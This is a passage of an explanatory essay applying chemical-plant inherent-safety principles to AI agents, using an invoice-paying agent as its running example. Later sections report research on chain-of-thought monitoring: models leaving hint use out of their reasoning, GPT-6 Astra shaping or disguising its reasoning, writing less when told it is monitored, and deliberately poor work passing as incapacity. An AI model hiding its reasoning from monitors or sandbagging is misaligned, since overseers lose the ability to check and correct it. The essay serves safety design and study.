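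A test on machines with no outside connection would not depend on such a setting. This isn't always practical, because a large model usually runs in a data centre and the test has to communicate with it. But a developer can provide a connection that leads only to the model, instead of a general connection with a list of blocked destinations.

### Does the label matter?

Hendershot remarks in CEP that the name of an appropriate design doesn't matter, which is a fair reply to much of this. If the company needs an assistant that answers suppliers at night, one that can't send mail is useless. A carefully maintained list of permitted recipients may then be the best design available, even if it is classed as active instead of inherent.

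The label matters because the list needs checking whenever a supplier changes address or a programmer adds a function, and a company that regards the list as inherent protection may stop checking it. This mistake is more serious in software than in a chemical plant, because an administrator can accidentally remove a permission check while trying to fix something else.

### Permissions under the four-part test

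For the mail assistant, the hazard is that confidential information leaves the company. A designer can cut the number of recipients, possible messages or routes out.

| Measure | Does harm fall even when safeguards fail? | What undoes the cut | Comparison with inherently safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved recipients | No, because the list is the safeguard | Editing the list | Only verbal |
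| Function limited to standard replies | Yes, for mail | Adding a general function | Holds in part |
| No sending function or sending credential | Yes, for mail | Adding both | Holds in part |
| No outgoing connection | Yes, for every electronic route | Installing new hardware | Holds |
| CaMeL's fixed program | Yes for hidden instructions, less for false data | Changing the software, or passing text to another agent | Holds in part |
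| CaMeL's policies | No, because the policies are the safeguard | Editing a policy | Only verbal |

Limiting an agent's mail function to standard replies is moderation, because the agent can still send mail, but in a milder form. Leaving out the function or the connection is closer to minimization, because it reduces the number of routes to harm. An ordinary permission is an added safeguard, because it leaves the function at full strength and blocks some of its uses.

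Leaving out the outbound connection is acceptable only if the assistant can still do its job. The company could copy incoming mail to an isolated machine over a one-way optical link, which has a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. The assistant could summarize the mail on that machine, and a clerk could read the summaries on screen. The assistant would have no way to send the mail back out over the link, although the clerk could still be persuaded to pass something on.

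The supplier disputes are more difficult. An agent that settles them has to write to suppliers in its own words, so it can't be limited to standard replies, and having a clerk send every message would lose much of the time the agent was supposed to save. If the company still wants the agent to work alone, it can withhold the payment function and any confidential data the disputes don't require, but it will have to rely on a safeguard for the messages the agent sends.

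## Does removing parts make an AI system less prone to error?

Each list, filter and approval step a company adds to its agent is one more part to maintain and can fail in its own way. Protective equipment causes the same problem in chemical plants. Kletz's answer was simplification, which means leaving out parts the plant doesn't need.

### A stronger vessel or a relief valve

*Is There a Simpler Solution?*, an ICI safety newsletter from November 1978, describes how engineers usually designed a plant, looked for hazards, and then added equipment to control them. Designers complained that the safety studies made plants complicated and expensive, but according to the newsletter, the studies only revealed weaknesses in the original design.

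In a row of vessels where the pressure falls from one to the next, a valve that sticks open between two of them lets the higher pressure reach the weaker vessel. The usual protection is a relief valve, which sends the contents to a flare to be burned. A vessel that can withstand the full upstream pressure needs neither the relief valve nor the flare for this purpose. Wilday points out in *The Safe Design of Chemical Plants with No Need for Pressure Relief* that relief systems may not open when needed, sometimes open when nothing is wrong, and require inspection for as long as the plant runs.

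People also disable safeguards. AIChE's *Keep Critical Safeguards Functional* describes an accident in which a vessel ruptured and injured 29 people. The site had disabled the relief valves because they had leaked after opening, and it had bypassed the interlock that should have limited the pressure.

Using a stronger vessel doesn't always solve the problem. An outside fire can weaken the metal until the vessel bursts below its design pressure, and a stronger vessel makes a bigger explosion if it bursts. Wilday concluded that designers could do without many relief systems, but that a plant with none would be difficult and expensive to build. Companies also order vessels early in a project, so it is often too late to change them when a safety study shows that a stronger one is needed.

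Simplifying sometimes means accepting a worse component. One ICI plant had a titanium blower for chlorine. Titanium reacts rapidly with dry chlorine, so the designers added elaborate controls to keep the gas wet. They replaced the blower with a rubber-covered steel one, which was less reliable but could tolerate dry chlorine, and the controls became much simpler.

Kletz argued that every unnecessary part gives people another chance to make a mistake, and that many accidents happen while someone is building or maintaining equipment. The Challenger space shuttle was lost because a rubber ring failed at a joint between two sections of a booster rocket. Engineers improved the ring, but Kletz asked whether the rocket's body had to be made in sections.

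He wasn't arguing for cheap plants. The same newsletter defends ICI's spending more than many of its competitors on gas detectors and trips, on the grounds that the company had fewer serious fires and explosions.

### Fifty steps at 99%

In an AI system, the parts include agents, tools, prompts and the filters that check a model's work. The simplest argument for having fewer of them comes from the reliability of a chain. Suppose the company's agent takes 50 steps to settle a dispute, gets each one right 99% of the time, and can't recover from a mistake. The chance that all 50 steps succeed is

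0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

or about 60%.

| Steps | Success at 99% a step | Success at 99.9% a step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 50 | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |

The calculation treats the steps as independent, but it also works for dependent steps if 99% is the chance that each step succeeds when all the earlier ones have. Its assumption that nobody catches a mistake is more doubtful.

Suppose the company adds a checker that catches and corrects 80% of the mistakes. The error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of finishing correctly rises to 90%, the same as if the company had removed 40 of the 50 steps.

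But a checker can also spoil good steps, for example by "correcting" an amount that was right. If it spoils one good step in every hundred, the chance of success falls to 55%, which is worse than having no checker. It breaks even at about 0.8 per hundred. A company therefore needs to know how often its checker damages good work, as well as how many mistakes it catches.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes redundancy and consensus, the opposite of Kletz's approach. If three copies of a model attempt each step and the system uses the majority answer, the chance of completing 50 steps rises from about 60% to 98.5%, provided that the copies err independently. But copies of one model share its weaknesses. If they make half of their mistakes together, the success rate can't exceed about 78%. That is still higher than a single copy's rate, so the arithmetic alone doesn't favour the simpler system.

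### Why teams of agents fail

Many developers divide a job among several agents, for example with one planning, another writing and a third reviewing. Each hand-off is a place where the system can fail, like the joint in Challenger's booster rocket. The best-known study of how these systems fail is by Cemri and colleagues (2025). *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reviews an early version, in which human experts used 150 tasks to examine five open-source frameworks for building such teams. The aim was to find out why the teams still did worse than single agents.

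The dataset later grew to 1,642 traces, or records of runs, from seven frameworks, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026). It sorts the failures into 14 types in three categories:

- Faults in the system's design, as when an agent disregards its task or its role.
- Misalignment between agents, as when one ignores what another has told it.
- Faults in verification, as when nobody checks the result properly or the work stops too early.

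Merging a team of agents into one would remove failures caused by misalignment between agents, but the remaining agent could still misread its task or neglect to check its work. Cemri and colleagues also tried giving the agents clearer roles and better coordination, but found this wasn't enough. They predicted that better models "will be insufficient to address the full taxonomy", though models have improved a great deal since.

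A catalogue of failures doesn't show what would have happened with fewer agents. The labels are also uncertain because a language model assigned them across the full dataset. *MAESTRO* (2026), a set of tests for multi-agent systems, found that models acting as judges could disagree about why a run had failed, even when given the same inputs and definitions.

Dividing the work differently may only replace one set of failures with another. The systems that Cemri and colleagues studied shared a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that keep private records and may work for different people. These agents avoid some of the earlier failures, such as resetting a shared conversation, but have new ones that can't arise in a shared workspace.

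*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 180 configurations. A team with a central coordinator did about 81% better than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into parts that agents can do in parallel. Every kind of team did 39–70% worse than a single agent on planning tasks where each step depended on the last. The supplier disputes are probably more like the planning tasks, since the reply to a supplier depends on what is in the records.

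Reviewers don't always help either. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents criticized one another's forecasts and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. In another case, agents working in sequence produced a confident probability because the later agents never checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance. These two cases don't show how often such failures happen.

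### Fixed workflows

A designer can also keep the model but take away its choice of steps by using a workflow, in which ordinary code fixes the order of the steps and calls a model at some of them. An agent that makes ten calls, choosing from four tools each time, can follow about a million different sequences, while a workflow without branches can follow only one.

Xia and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with *Agentless*, a program that repairs software in three fixed stages: it locates the fault, writes several possible repairs and tests them. It solved 32% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a standard set of programming tasks, for about $0.70 each, and no open-source agent did better at the time. Agents built on later models are much better at programming, so fixed stages may have helped partly because the earlier models were weak.

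A workflow can handle only the cases its programmers foresaw. That is enough for invoices that always go through the same three steps, but a supplier dispute may need a step that nobody planned. If programmers add a branch for every exception, the workflow can become as hard to understand as the agent it replaced.

### The rule of least power

Giving an AI system fewer tools doesn't necessarily make it simpler in the way that matters for safety. Replacing an agent's 40 narrow tools with a command line leaves it with fewer parts but lets it do more damage, because a command line can do the work of all 40 and much more.

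A principle from web design gives a better measure. Berners-Lee and Mendelsohn (2006) advised designers to choose the least powerful language suitable for the purpose in *The Principle of Least Power*, a draft for the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). The W3C's architecture group approved the final version, "The Rule of Least Power", in March 2006 (Quint, 2006). A language is more powerful if people can express more in it. For instance, a company can publish its prices as a table or as a program that displays them. Anyone can search or sort the table, but people may have to run the program to find out the prices.

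The rule was meant to make information on the web easy to reuse. In an exchange preserved in Mendelsohn (2012), the programmer Kevin Braun doubted that it was intended as a broad principle of software architecture. Applying it to safety needs a further reason, which is that software can check text written in a limited language more thoroughly before acting on it.

| What the model can write | What software can establish in advance |
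|---|---|
| One of twelve categories | Every possible result |
| The number of an unpaid invoice | Which bill the company will pay, and how much |
| A list of payments | The total, and whether any bill appears twice |
| A program in a general language | Often very little |

No general method can predict what every possible program will do. A company that needs a list of payments should therefore ask the model for a list rather than a program that makes the payments.

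### Parts that fit only one way

The closest AI counterpart to simplification is based on equipment that people can't assemble wrongly. After maintenance at one plant, workers found that important relief valves had been refitted backwards because the inlet and outlet flanges were identical. The plant changed the flanges so the valves fitted only the right way round. AIChE also reports that plants commonly use a unique fitting for nitrogen so that nobody can connect a nitrogen line to compressed air or water.

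In an article published by AIChE (2014), the engineer William Levinson traces this approach to the Ford Motor Company, where the motto was "can't rather than don't". Signs telling workers to keep their hands out of punch presses had failed to prevent thousands of injuries across American industry. Ford designed presses that started only when the worker pushed two buttons, one with each hand, which kept both hands out of the press.

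A model can ignore an instruction to "reply only with a number", just as a person can ignore a sign. A typed tool call is more like the flange, because software enforces a type, which is a rule about what kind of value may go in each place. For example, a payment function might require a supplier number from the company's records and an amount between €0.01 and €5,000, and refuse to run if either is missing or invalid.

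Constrained output applies the rule earlier, while the model is writing. A language model produces text one token at a time, giving each possible token a probability and then choosing one. Before each choice, software sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose the model is about to write an amount and gives "five" a probability of 60%, "5" 30% and "7" 10%. If the format allows only digits, "five" drops out, and "5" and "7" rise to 75% and 25%. This prevents a malformed amount, but if the correct amount is 5, it also raises the chance of a wrong digit from 10% to 25%.

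A fixed output format can also hide a problem. If an invoice is illegible, a model that has to write a number will write one, when it might otherwise have written "unreadable". A good format therefore lets the model decline to answer.

*MASLab* (2025), a comparison of multi-agent methods, reports how much malformed output contributed to failures in one method, AgentVerse, which asks a model to list the agents to recruit in a fixed format. With a 14-billion-parameter model, format errors accounted for about 22% of failures on a set of science questions, 53% on a broader test and 57% on mathematics. These figures are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose this case as an outlier and the published shares for the science questions add up to 102%. Constrained output could have prevented most of the format errors, but some of those runs would then have ended in a wrong answer.

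### A well-formed command that is wrong

AIChE (2022) describes an accident in which an operator meant to open the bottom valve of one reactor but opened the valve on an identical reactor nearby, which was running. The action was well formed and the valve worked as designed. The operator had apparently bypassed an interlock that should have kept the valve shut.

Typed calls leave the same gap. If the company has 400 suppliers and the payment function accepts any amount up to €5,000 in whole cents, there are 200 million valid commands (400 × 500,000), but only one is right for a given invoice. An agent that paid supplier 271 instead of supplier 217 would still pass every type check.

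These failures are also harder to notice. A malformed command stops the program and produces an error message, whereas *MAESTRO* found that faulty runs of multi-agent systems often finish without any clear sign of error. A company that counts error messages may therefore overestimate how much constrained output has improved its agent's accuracy.

Narrower input types limit the errors an agent can make. If the payment function accepts only the number of an unpaid invoice and looks up the supplier and amount itself, an agent with 200 unpaid invoices can issue only 200 different payment commands. It can't invent a payee or change the amount, but it can still pay a disputed bill or a fraudulent invoice that is already in the records.

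The company can also make similar things less alike, which would have helped the operator with the identical reactors. For example, international bank account numbers contain two check digits calculated from the rest, so swapping two digits nearly always gives an invalid number. The check digits catch slips but not fraud, because a fraudster's account number is valid.

*Maat* (2026) proposes similar fixed rules for the hand-offs between agents. For example, software checks that every required field is present and that names stay consistent from one agent to the next. The paper matches these checks to several of the failure types Cemri and colleagues identified, but doesn't claim that the checks solve all of them.

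### Hiding the complexity in one model

The most serious objection to counting parts is that a designer can reduce the count without making the system simpler. If a company replaces five small models and the code between them with one large model, the count falls to one. But the large model still has to do everything the five did, and its billions of parameters are harder to inspect than the code they replaced. Kroll and colleagues say that large models in general only appear to be single components.

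Chemical engineers combine parts too. Hendershot describes a process for making methyl acetate that originally needed a reactor and nine columns. A new design carried out the reaction inside a distillation column and needed only three columns in total. This simplified the process because it also removed pipework, flanges and instruments, and because engineers understand reaction and distillation well enough to predict how the combined column will behave. Nobody can yet predict a large model's behaviour in that way, though some researchers are trying to build models that people can interpret.

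In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) accept that the model will remain opaque and ask how to avoid relying on it. They contrast two approaches. One is to try to make the AI itself trustworthy through training, internal guardrails and testing. The other, which they favour, is to rely on the AI as little as possible and surround it with simpler components that engineers understand thoroughly.

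Their reason is that testing alone can't provide enough confidence. Suppose the company wants 95% confidence that its agent makes a ruinous payment no more than once in a million invoices. It would have to process about three million invoices without such a payment, which would take 41 years at 200 a day. For the most critical systems, Bloomfield and Rushby give a typical target of less than one failure in a billion demands. Engineers reach such targets by understanding how a system works, which they can't do for the inner workings of a trained model.

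A guard for the payment function could be a short program that checks whether the invoice is unpaid, the supplier is known and the day's total is below a limit. A programmer can read all of it and test every branch. The company then needs to trust only the guard on those three points, and can assume the model will get them wrong.

Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that the approach has limits. A guard needs a clear definition of what is unsafe, and sometimes it needs AI itself. For example, a guard that stops a self-driving car from hitting other vehicles must first recognize them. For such cases they propose layers of guards, in which simpler or different systems check the guards that use AI, and the last layer is conventional software.

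This is sound engineering, but it adds parts and leaves the hazard in place, so it isn't simplification in Kletz's sense. It does mean that less of the system has to work correctly. The ICI engineers made a similar choice when they accepted a less reliable blower to get controls that were easier to understand.

### Simplification under the four-part test

Here the hazard is a harmful action that someone or something takes by mistake. The quantity to reduce could be the number of parts in the system or the number of ways they can act.

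| What the designer cuts | Does harm fall even when safeguards fail? | What undoes the cut | Comparison with simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps or agents | Success rises on some tasks and falls on others, and harm is unmeasured | Adding a step or an agent | Only verbal |
| Filters and checkers | It depends on how much good work they spoil | Switching them back on | Only verbal |
| Possible sequences of actions, by fixing the workflow | Yes, for sequences that the code doesn't contain | Rewriting the workflow | Holds in part |
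| Forms of command that a tool accepts | Yes for malformed commands, no for wrong ones | Rewriting the tool | Holds in part |
| Number of models, by merging them into one | No evidence that it does | Dividing the work again | Only verbal |

The conclusion about typed commands assumes that the restriction is built into the function. An editable list of permitted values would be an ordinary permission. If the payment function has no code for accepting a payee or an amount, a programmer would have to add some before the agent could choose either. That is hard to do by accident, though much easier than replacing the flanges on a pipe.

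## Are transparent architectures a form of simplification?

A transparent architecture, in which people can see how a model arrives at its outputs, is the most obvious AI counterpart of simplification. A programmer can check the restricted payment function in a few minutes because it contains so little code, and a transparent architecture would make the model itself easier to check too.

There is a good case for treating transparent architectures as a form of simplification. Like an unnecessary part in a plant, an opaque model makes mistakes more likely, because everyone who trains, tests or uses it has to guess what it has learned. Varshney and Alemzadeh proposed interpretable models as inherently safe design. They excluded explanations constructed afterwards for an opaque model, because such an explanation is not the rule the model uses.

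A window in a reactor lets operators see inside, but it doesn't reduce the amount of cyclohexane there. Kletz had a separate principle, making status clear, for features that let people see what equipment is doing. That principle may describe transparent AI better than simplification does.

### Valves that show their position

The stem of a rising-stem valve moves outwards as the valve opens, so an operator can see whether it is open. A fixed-stem valve gives no such sign, as CCPS's *An Error Trap Can Be Catastrophic* (2024) illustrates. Kletz also preferred figure-8 plates for blocking pipes. One half of the 8 is solid and the other is a ring. Workers bolt one half into the pipe, and the half that sticks out shows which half is inside.

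People can also misread a sign. CCPS's *Is this valve open?* (2006) describes an open valve whose handle lay across the pipe, which normally means "closed". The handle had a square collar, so it could be fitted in two positions. An indicator on the valve showed the true position, but the confusing handle was still one cause of an incident that injured six people.

The best-known misleading indicator was a light on the control panel of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. It showed only whether a relief valve was receiving the electrical signal that opened it. On 28 March 1979 the valve opened to release pressure and stuck open. The light went out, and the operators concluded that the valve had closed. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours before someone closed a second valve on the same line, and about half of the reactor core melted. High temperatures in the pipe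 beyond the relief valve were evidence of the leak, but the operators attributed them to a smaller leak they already knew about. US regulators later required plants to install indicators that detect the position of such valves directly.

A direct indicator would have revealed the stuck valve, but someone would still have had to notice the reading and close the second valve. Showing status clearly therefore makes an accident less likely but does not remove the hazard.

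### Models small enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. An explanation that matches an opaque model's decisions 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%. An explanation that matched every decision would be an equally good model and could replace the original.

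Rudin's main example was COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. It can use more than 130 items of information, and its formula is secret, so a typing error in one item can change a score without anyone noticing. Three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately. Rudin argued that such results are to be expected, because if many different models fit the same data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

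The company could use a model of this kind to decide which invoices a clerk should check:

| Question | Points if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Have the supplier's bank details changed in the last 30 days? | 3 |
| Is there no matching purchase order? | 2 |
| Is this the supplier's first invoice? | 2 |
| Is the amount above €5,000? | 1 |

The clerk checks every invoice that scores 3 or more. An invoice for €6,200 from a familiar supplier, with no purchase order, scores 2 + 1 = 3 and goes to the clerk.

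Four yes-or-no questions allow only 16 combinations of answers (2^4), so a bookkeeper can go through all of them. Twelve lead to a check. One of the four that don't is a first invoice for less than €5,000 that quotes a genuine order number. A fraudster who had seen an order could easily send such an invoice. Giving first invoices 3 points means that these are checked too.

This model does remove a hazard, because none of its questions covers typefaces and so it can't learn to treat invoices in a particular typeface as trustworthy. A neural network that reads the whole invoice might. But the hazard is absent because of the model's small size, not its transparency. The rule would still ignore typefaces if the company kept it secret from its own staff. A rule with 500 questions would be just as open to inspection, but nobody could check all 2^500 combinations of answers.

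Readable rules help in a different way, by letting people find bad patterns that the model did learn. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. A readable one contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the rule to send them home would have put them in danger. The researchers could delete that rule from the readable model, but they decided against using a more accurate neural network because they could not tell what else it had learned.

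Simple models are still competitive on tables whose columns have clear meanings, as in credit, criminal justice and much of medicine. For example, doctors can estimate a critically ill patient's risk of seizures with 2HELPS2B, a six-item score designed with the help of machine learning. Newer methods for tables have become more accurate since 2019, so a company should compare models on its own data instead of assuming that a simple one is just as accurate. For images and ordinary language, nobody has found a short scoring rule that comes close to the accuracy of a neural network.

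### Large models with fewer connections

Some researchers are therefore trying to make neural networks themselves easier to read. In an ordinary "dense" network, nearly every weight (a parameter that connects two units) is nonzero, and a single unit often takes part in several unrelated tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

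They then took 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right mark, and removed everything a model didn't need for each one, leaving a "circuit". The circuits were about a sixteenth the size of those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The quotation circuit uses one unit to detect an opening quotation mark and another to record whether it is single or double. A later part of the model then copies the type to the end. These components had 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit used nine of them.

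Another circuit counts how deeply one list is nested inside another. The model measures depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text. Suppose it treats a list as nested if the average exceeds 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, so the model correctly treats the list as nested, but two in 100 tokens give 0.02, so it mistakes the nested list for an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of failure from the circuit, and the model did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

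That is impressive evidence of understanding, because the researchers could predict an error on inputs they had not tried. Removing the error would take a further step, though. The sparse model had the error too, so having few connections didn't prevent it.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. A training run that costs $1 million for a dense model would cost $100 million to $1 billion for a sparse one. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the most capable models, and they found it hard to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope to build a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to use sparse models to study particular behaviours of dense ones, such as deception.

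Later research has examined how much of a sparse model people can explain without choosing a task in advance. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking".

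To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

recovery = 1 − (remaining increase in error ÷ full increase in error)

If removing a weight raises the error by 100 units, and restoring it where the rule applies leaves an increase of 20, recovery is 0.8. The rule passed if recovery was at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 0.25. A rule also failed if it applied to more than half of the text, since a rule that covers everything explains nothing. The strictest results required a rule to keep working on fresh text:

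| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, trained on code | 15% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary small dense model | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best case 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, and an engineer would want to know more than that about a part.

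### Models with labelled concepts

Another design keeps the network dense but makes its output depend on concepts that have names. Before the model chooses a word, it estimates how strongly each concept is present, then adds up the effects:

score of a word = Σ (strength of concept × effect of concept on that word) + remainder

In a letter about an unpaid invoice, for example, a concept labelled "late payment" might raise the score of "overdue". Someone who dislikes the result can see which concepts contributed most and weaken one of them.

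This approach has been used in much larger models than weight sparsity has. In February 2026, Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. It uses about 33,000 labeled concepts and about 100,000 more that it formed during training. The company says the model has about 90% of the ability of comparable models and needed less training data. That is a far smaller drawback than a hundredfold increase in computation, but the company's claim needs independent checking.

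A concept's label may not describe everything the concept encodes. In earlier models of this type, researchers found that a concept's strength could carry information unrelated to its name, so a concept labelled "late payment" might also encode which supplier wrote the letter. The unlabelled concepts and the remainder can encode any information. Turning down the concept for a dangerous subject therefore doesn't show that the model has lost its knowledge of that subject, and whoever runs the model can turn the concept up again, as with the modules that Roland and colleagues built.

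### Reasoning that people can read

The most widely used form of transparency is the chain of thought, the reasoning text that many current models write before an answer or action. It needs no special architecture, and a person or another model can check it for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test.

In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and other organizations published a joint paper on "chain-of-thought monitorability", or how well a monitor can work by reading a model's written reasoning. They gave two reasons to expect such monitoring to work. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes each token, so for hard tasks it has to use the text as working memory. Models also tend to reason aloud even when they don't need to, because they learned from human writing.

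The paper called this opportunity fragile. Developers might train models to produce reasoning that looks good, or build models that reason without writing their reasoning down. Even ordinary training for correct answers might gradually make the written reasoning less readable. The paper recommended that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release a model.

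Earlier in 2025, Anthropic had reported how often models' written reasoning leaves something out. Its researchers asked models a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one of the answers. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. In these cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions, because Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint.

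These questions were often easy enough that a model could use the hint without writing about it, so the result is weaker evidence about long tasks, where a model needs to write notes.

### Less readable reasoning in GPT-6 Astra

The decline that the joint paper warned about has since appeared in a leading model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with its new flagship in September, reports a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

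The main measure combines two rates, the share of problem cases that a monitor catches and the share of harmless cases that it clears. Multiplying them gives

score = share caught × share cleared

OpenAI compared monitors that saw only a model's reasoning, only its actions and outputs, or both. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 90% scores 0.81, while one that flags everything catches 100%, clears none and scores 0. Monitors that saw only reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol, mostly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and less informative, and sometimes absent. The gap narrowed where the two models' reasoning was equally long. Monitors that saw everything also generally scored lower on Astra, but those that saw only actions and outputs scored higher.

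OpenAI also tested how well models can control the form of their reasoning, since a model that can shape its reasoning on request might be able to disguise it. OpenAI gave each model a problem and an instruction, such as alternating capital and small letters while reasoning. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the earlier GPT-5.5. In one case, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra answered correctly, though its reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk.

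Nobody yet knows the cause. Forkast, a news site, links the less legible reasoning to "recurrent depth", a design in which a model repeats some of its internal computation before writing. But OpenAI is quite confident that no change in architecture explains the rise in control, and fairly confident that it didn't directly reward Astra for how its reasoning looked. The rise coincided with a growing ability to do tasks without written reasoning. That suggests the text is becoming less necessary to the model, which would weaken the better of the joint paper's two reasons for optimism.

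Some of OpenAI's findings are reassuring. The company found no sign that Astra can hide reasoning it needs inside ordinary text about something else. Its *Safety overview* (2026) adds that the findings about evading monitors come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. But good behaviour doesn't make up for a poor indicator, because developers use the indicator partly to check the behaviour. According to The Stack, Tomek Korbak, a lead author of the joint paper who now works at OpenAI, said that monitoring the chain of thought "has no good substitute now".

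### Is the reasoning a stem or a light?

An AI system's written reasoning can resemble either the rising stem of a valve or the indicator light at Three Mile Island. The stem reliably shows whether the valve is open because it is part of the mechanism, and the valve can't normally open without moving it. The light was connected to the command sent to the valve, so it no longer matched the valve's position when the valve stuck.

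If a task is hard enough that the model has to use its text as working memory, the text is part of the mechanism, like the stem. If the model can do the task without writing, the text is more like the light. People learn to trust it because it usually matches what the model did, but it doesn't have to match. The sunlit desk is an extreme example, since the reasoning had no connection to the answer. Whether a chain of thought is a reliable sign therefore depends on the task and the model, and a task that required written reasoning may no longer require it when a company installs a more capable model.

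The comparison with the light at Three Mile Island is limited because a model's written reasoning can change when the model is told it will be monitored, whereas the light behaved the same whether or not anyone was watching. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor would read it.

A record from the system that an agent acted on is the equivalent of a direct position indicator. If the invoice agent writes in its reasoning that it paid supplier 217, but the bank's record shows a payment to supplier 271, the clerk should trust the bank's record. Records of actions can't entirely replace reasoning, because, as OpenAI points out, a model that deliberately does poor work may look the same from outside as one that can't do better.

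### Smaller models inside better programs

If a model's reasoning is a better sign when the model needs it, a designer could choose a model that needs it more. Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, made a similar argument in 2023. He thought it was safer to reach a given level of ability with smaller models inside a better agent program, which divides a task into steps that people understand, than with a large model that handles most of the task internally.

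He had several reasons. People can follow what the system is doing between steps and intervene. People would approve of each step, so the system has less opportunity to pursue a plan they would reject. He also thought that a model is less likely to learn to deceive its developers if it is simpler and they rely less on training the whole system for results.

The difference depends on how much a model can do before it has to write something down. Suppose a dispute takes a bookkeeper 60 minutes. A model that can do only one minute's worth of that work without writing has to write down about 60 steps, while one that can do ten minutes' worth may need only six. OpenAI cites AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the length of task Astra can do without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

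Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected at the time that developers would train agents on complicated tasks from start to finish, and that the planning would then move inside the model. He expected written reasoning to become a less accurate account of models' thinking as they improved. Christiano accepted that this would happen for questions of any fixed difficulty, but expected models to still need written steps for harder ones. The results for Astra fit both predictions. This is a problem for anyone who relies on reading an agent's reasoning about routine work, but less of a problem for long, difficult projects.

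Christiano also expected developers to use written steps to produce better work and then train the model on the results. That training would move much of the reasoning from the written steps back into the model's parameters, even if it rewarded sensible steps instead of successful outcomes.

His approach also conflicts with simplification, because a longer chain of steps fails more often. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nobody corrects mistakes, a chain of sixty written steps succeeds 55% of the time, while a chain of six succeeds 94% of the time. The longer chain is worth having only if its readers catch enough of the additional mistakes.

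### Removing a hazard or helping someone notice it

Under the four-part test, a transparent design has to do more than reveal a fault. It has to cut something that causes harm.

| Design | What the designer cuts | Effect on the hazard | Comparison with simplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short scoring rule | Inputs and rules | Removes patterns that the rule has no way to use | Holds in part |
| Weight-sparse model | Connections | Makes faults easier to find | Only verbal |
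| Model with labelled concepts | The influence of one concept | Makes it easier to see and adjust | Only verbal |
| Written reasoning | Nothing | May help a monitor notice it | Only verbal |
| Smaller model in a better program | Work done without writing | Leaves less room for hidden planning, if Christiano is right | Holds in part |

The scoring rule meets the fourth condition, because nobody can make it respond to typefaces without adding a question. It falls short on the third because its remaining mistakes might still do more harm than those of a more accurate model. A smaller model also meets the fourth condition if nobody can retrain it or connect it to a stronger one, because the only way to restore the hidden work would then be to replace the model. But nobody has measured whether harm would fall, as Christiano argues it would. A weight-sparse model fails the second condition for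 most practical jobs because of its cost.

The other designs mainly make status clear, which can still be valuable. The company needs a language model for the supplier disputes and can't read the whole model, so it might keep the agent's written reasoning and check the agent's account of each payment against the bank's record. However, the reasoning will often include quotes from invoices and letters, so keeping it adds to the personal data that a thief could find in the logs.

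## Can AI systems be built so that failures do little damage?

A company can learn from its bank record that its agent paid the wrong supplier, but only after the money has gone. Chemical engineers also plan for what happens after a failure. Limitation of effects keeps the damage small, error tolerance lets equipment survive a fault or a mistake, and avoiding knock-on effects stops one failure from causing another.

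### Bunds, distance and strong pipes

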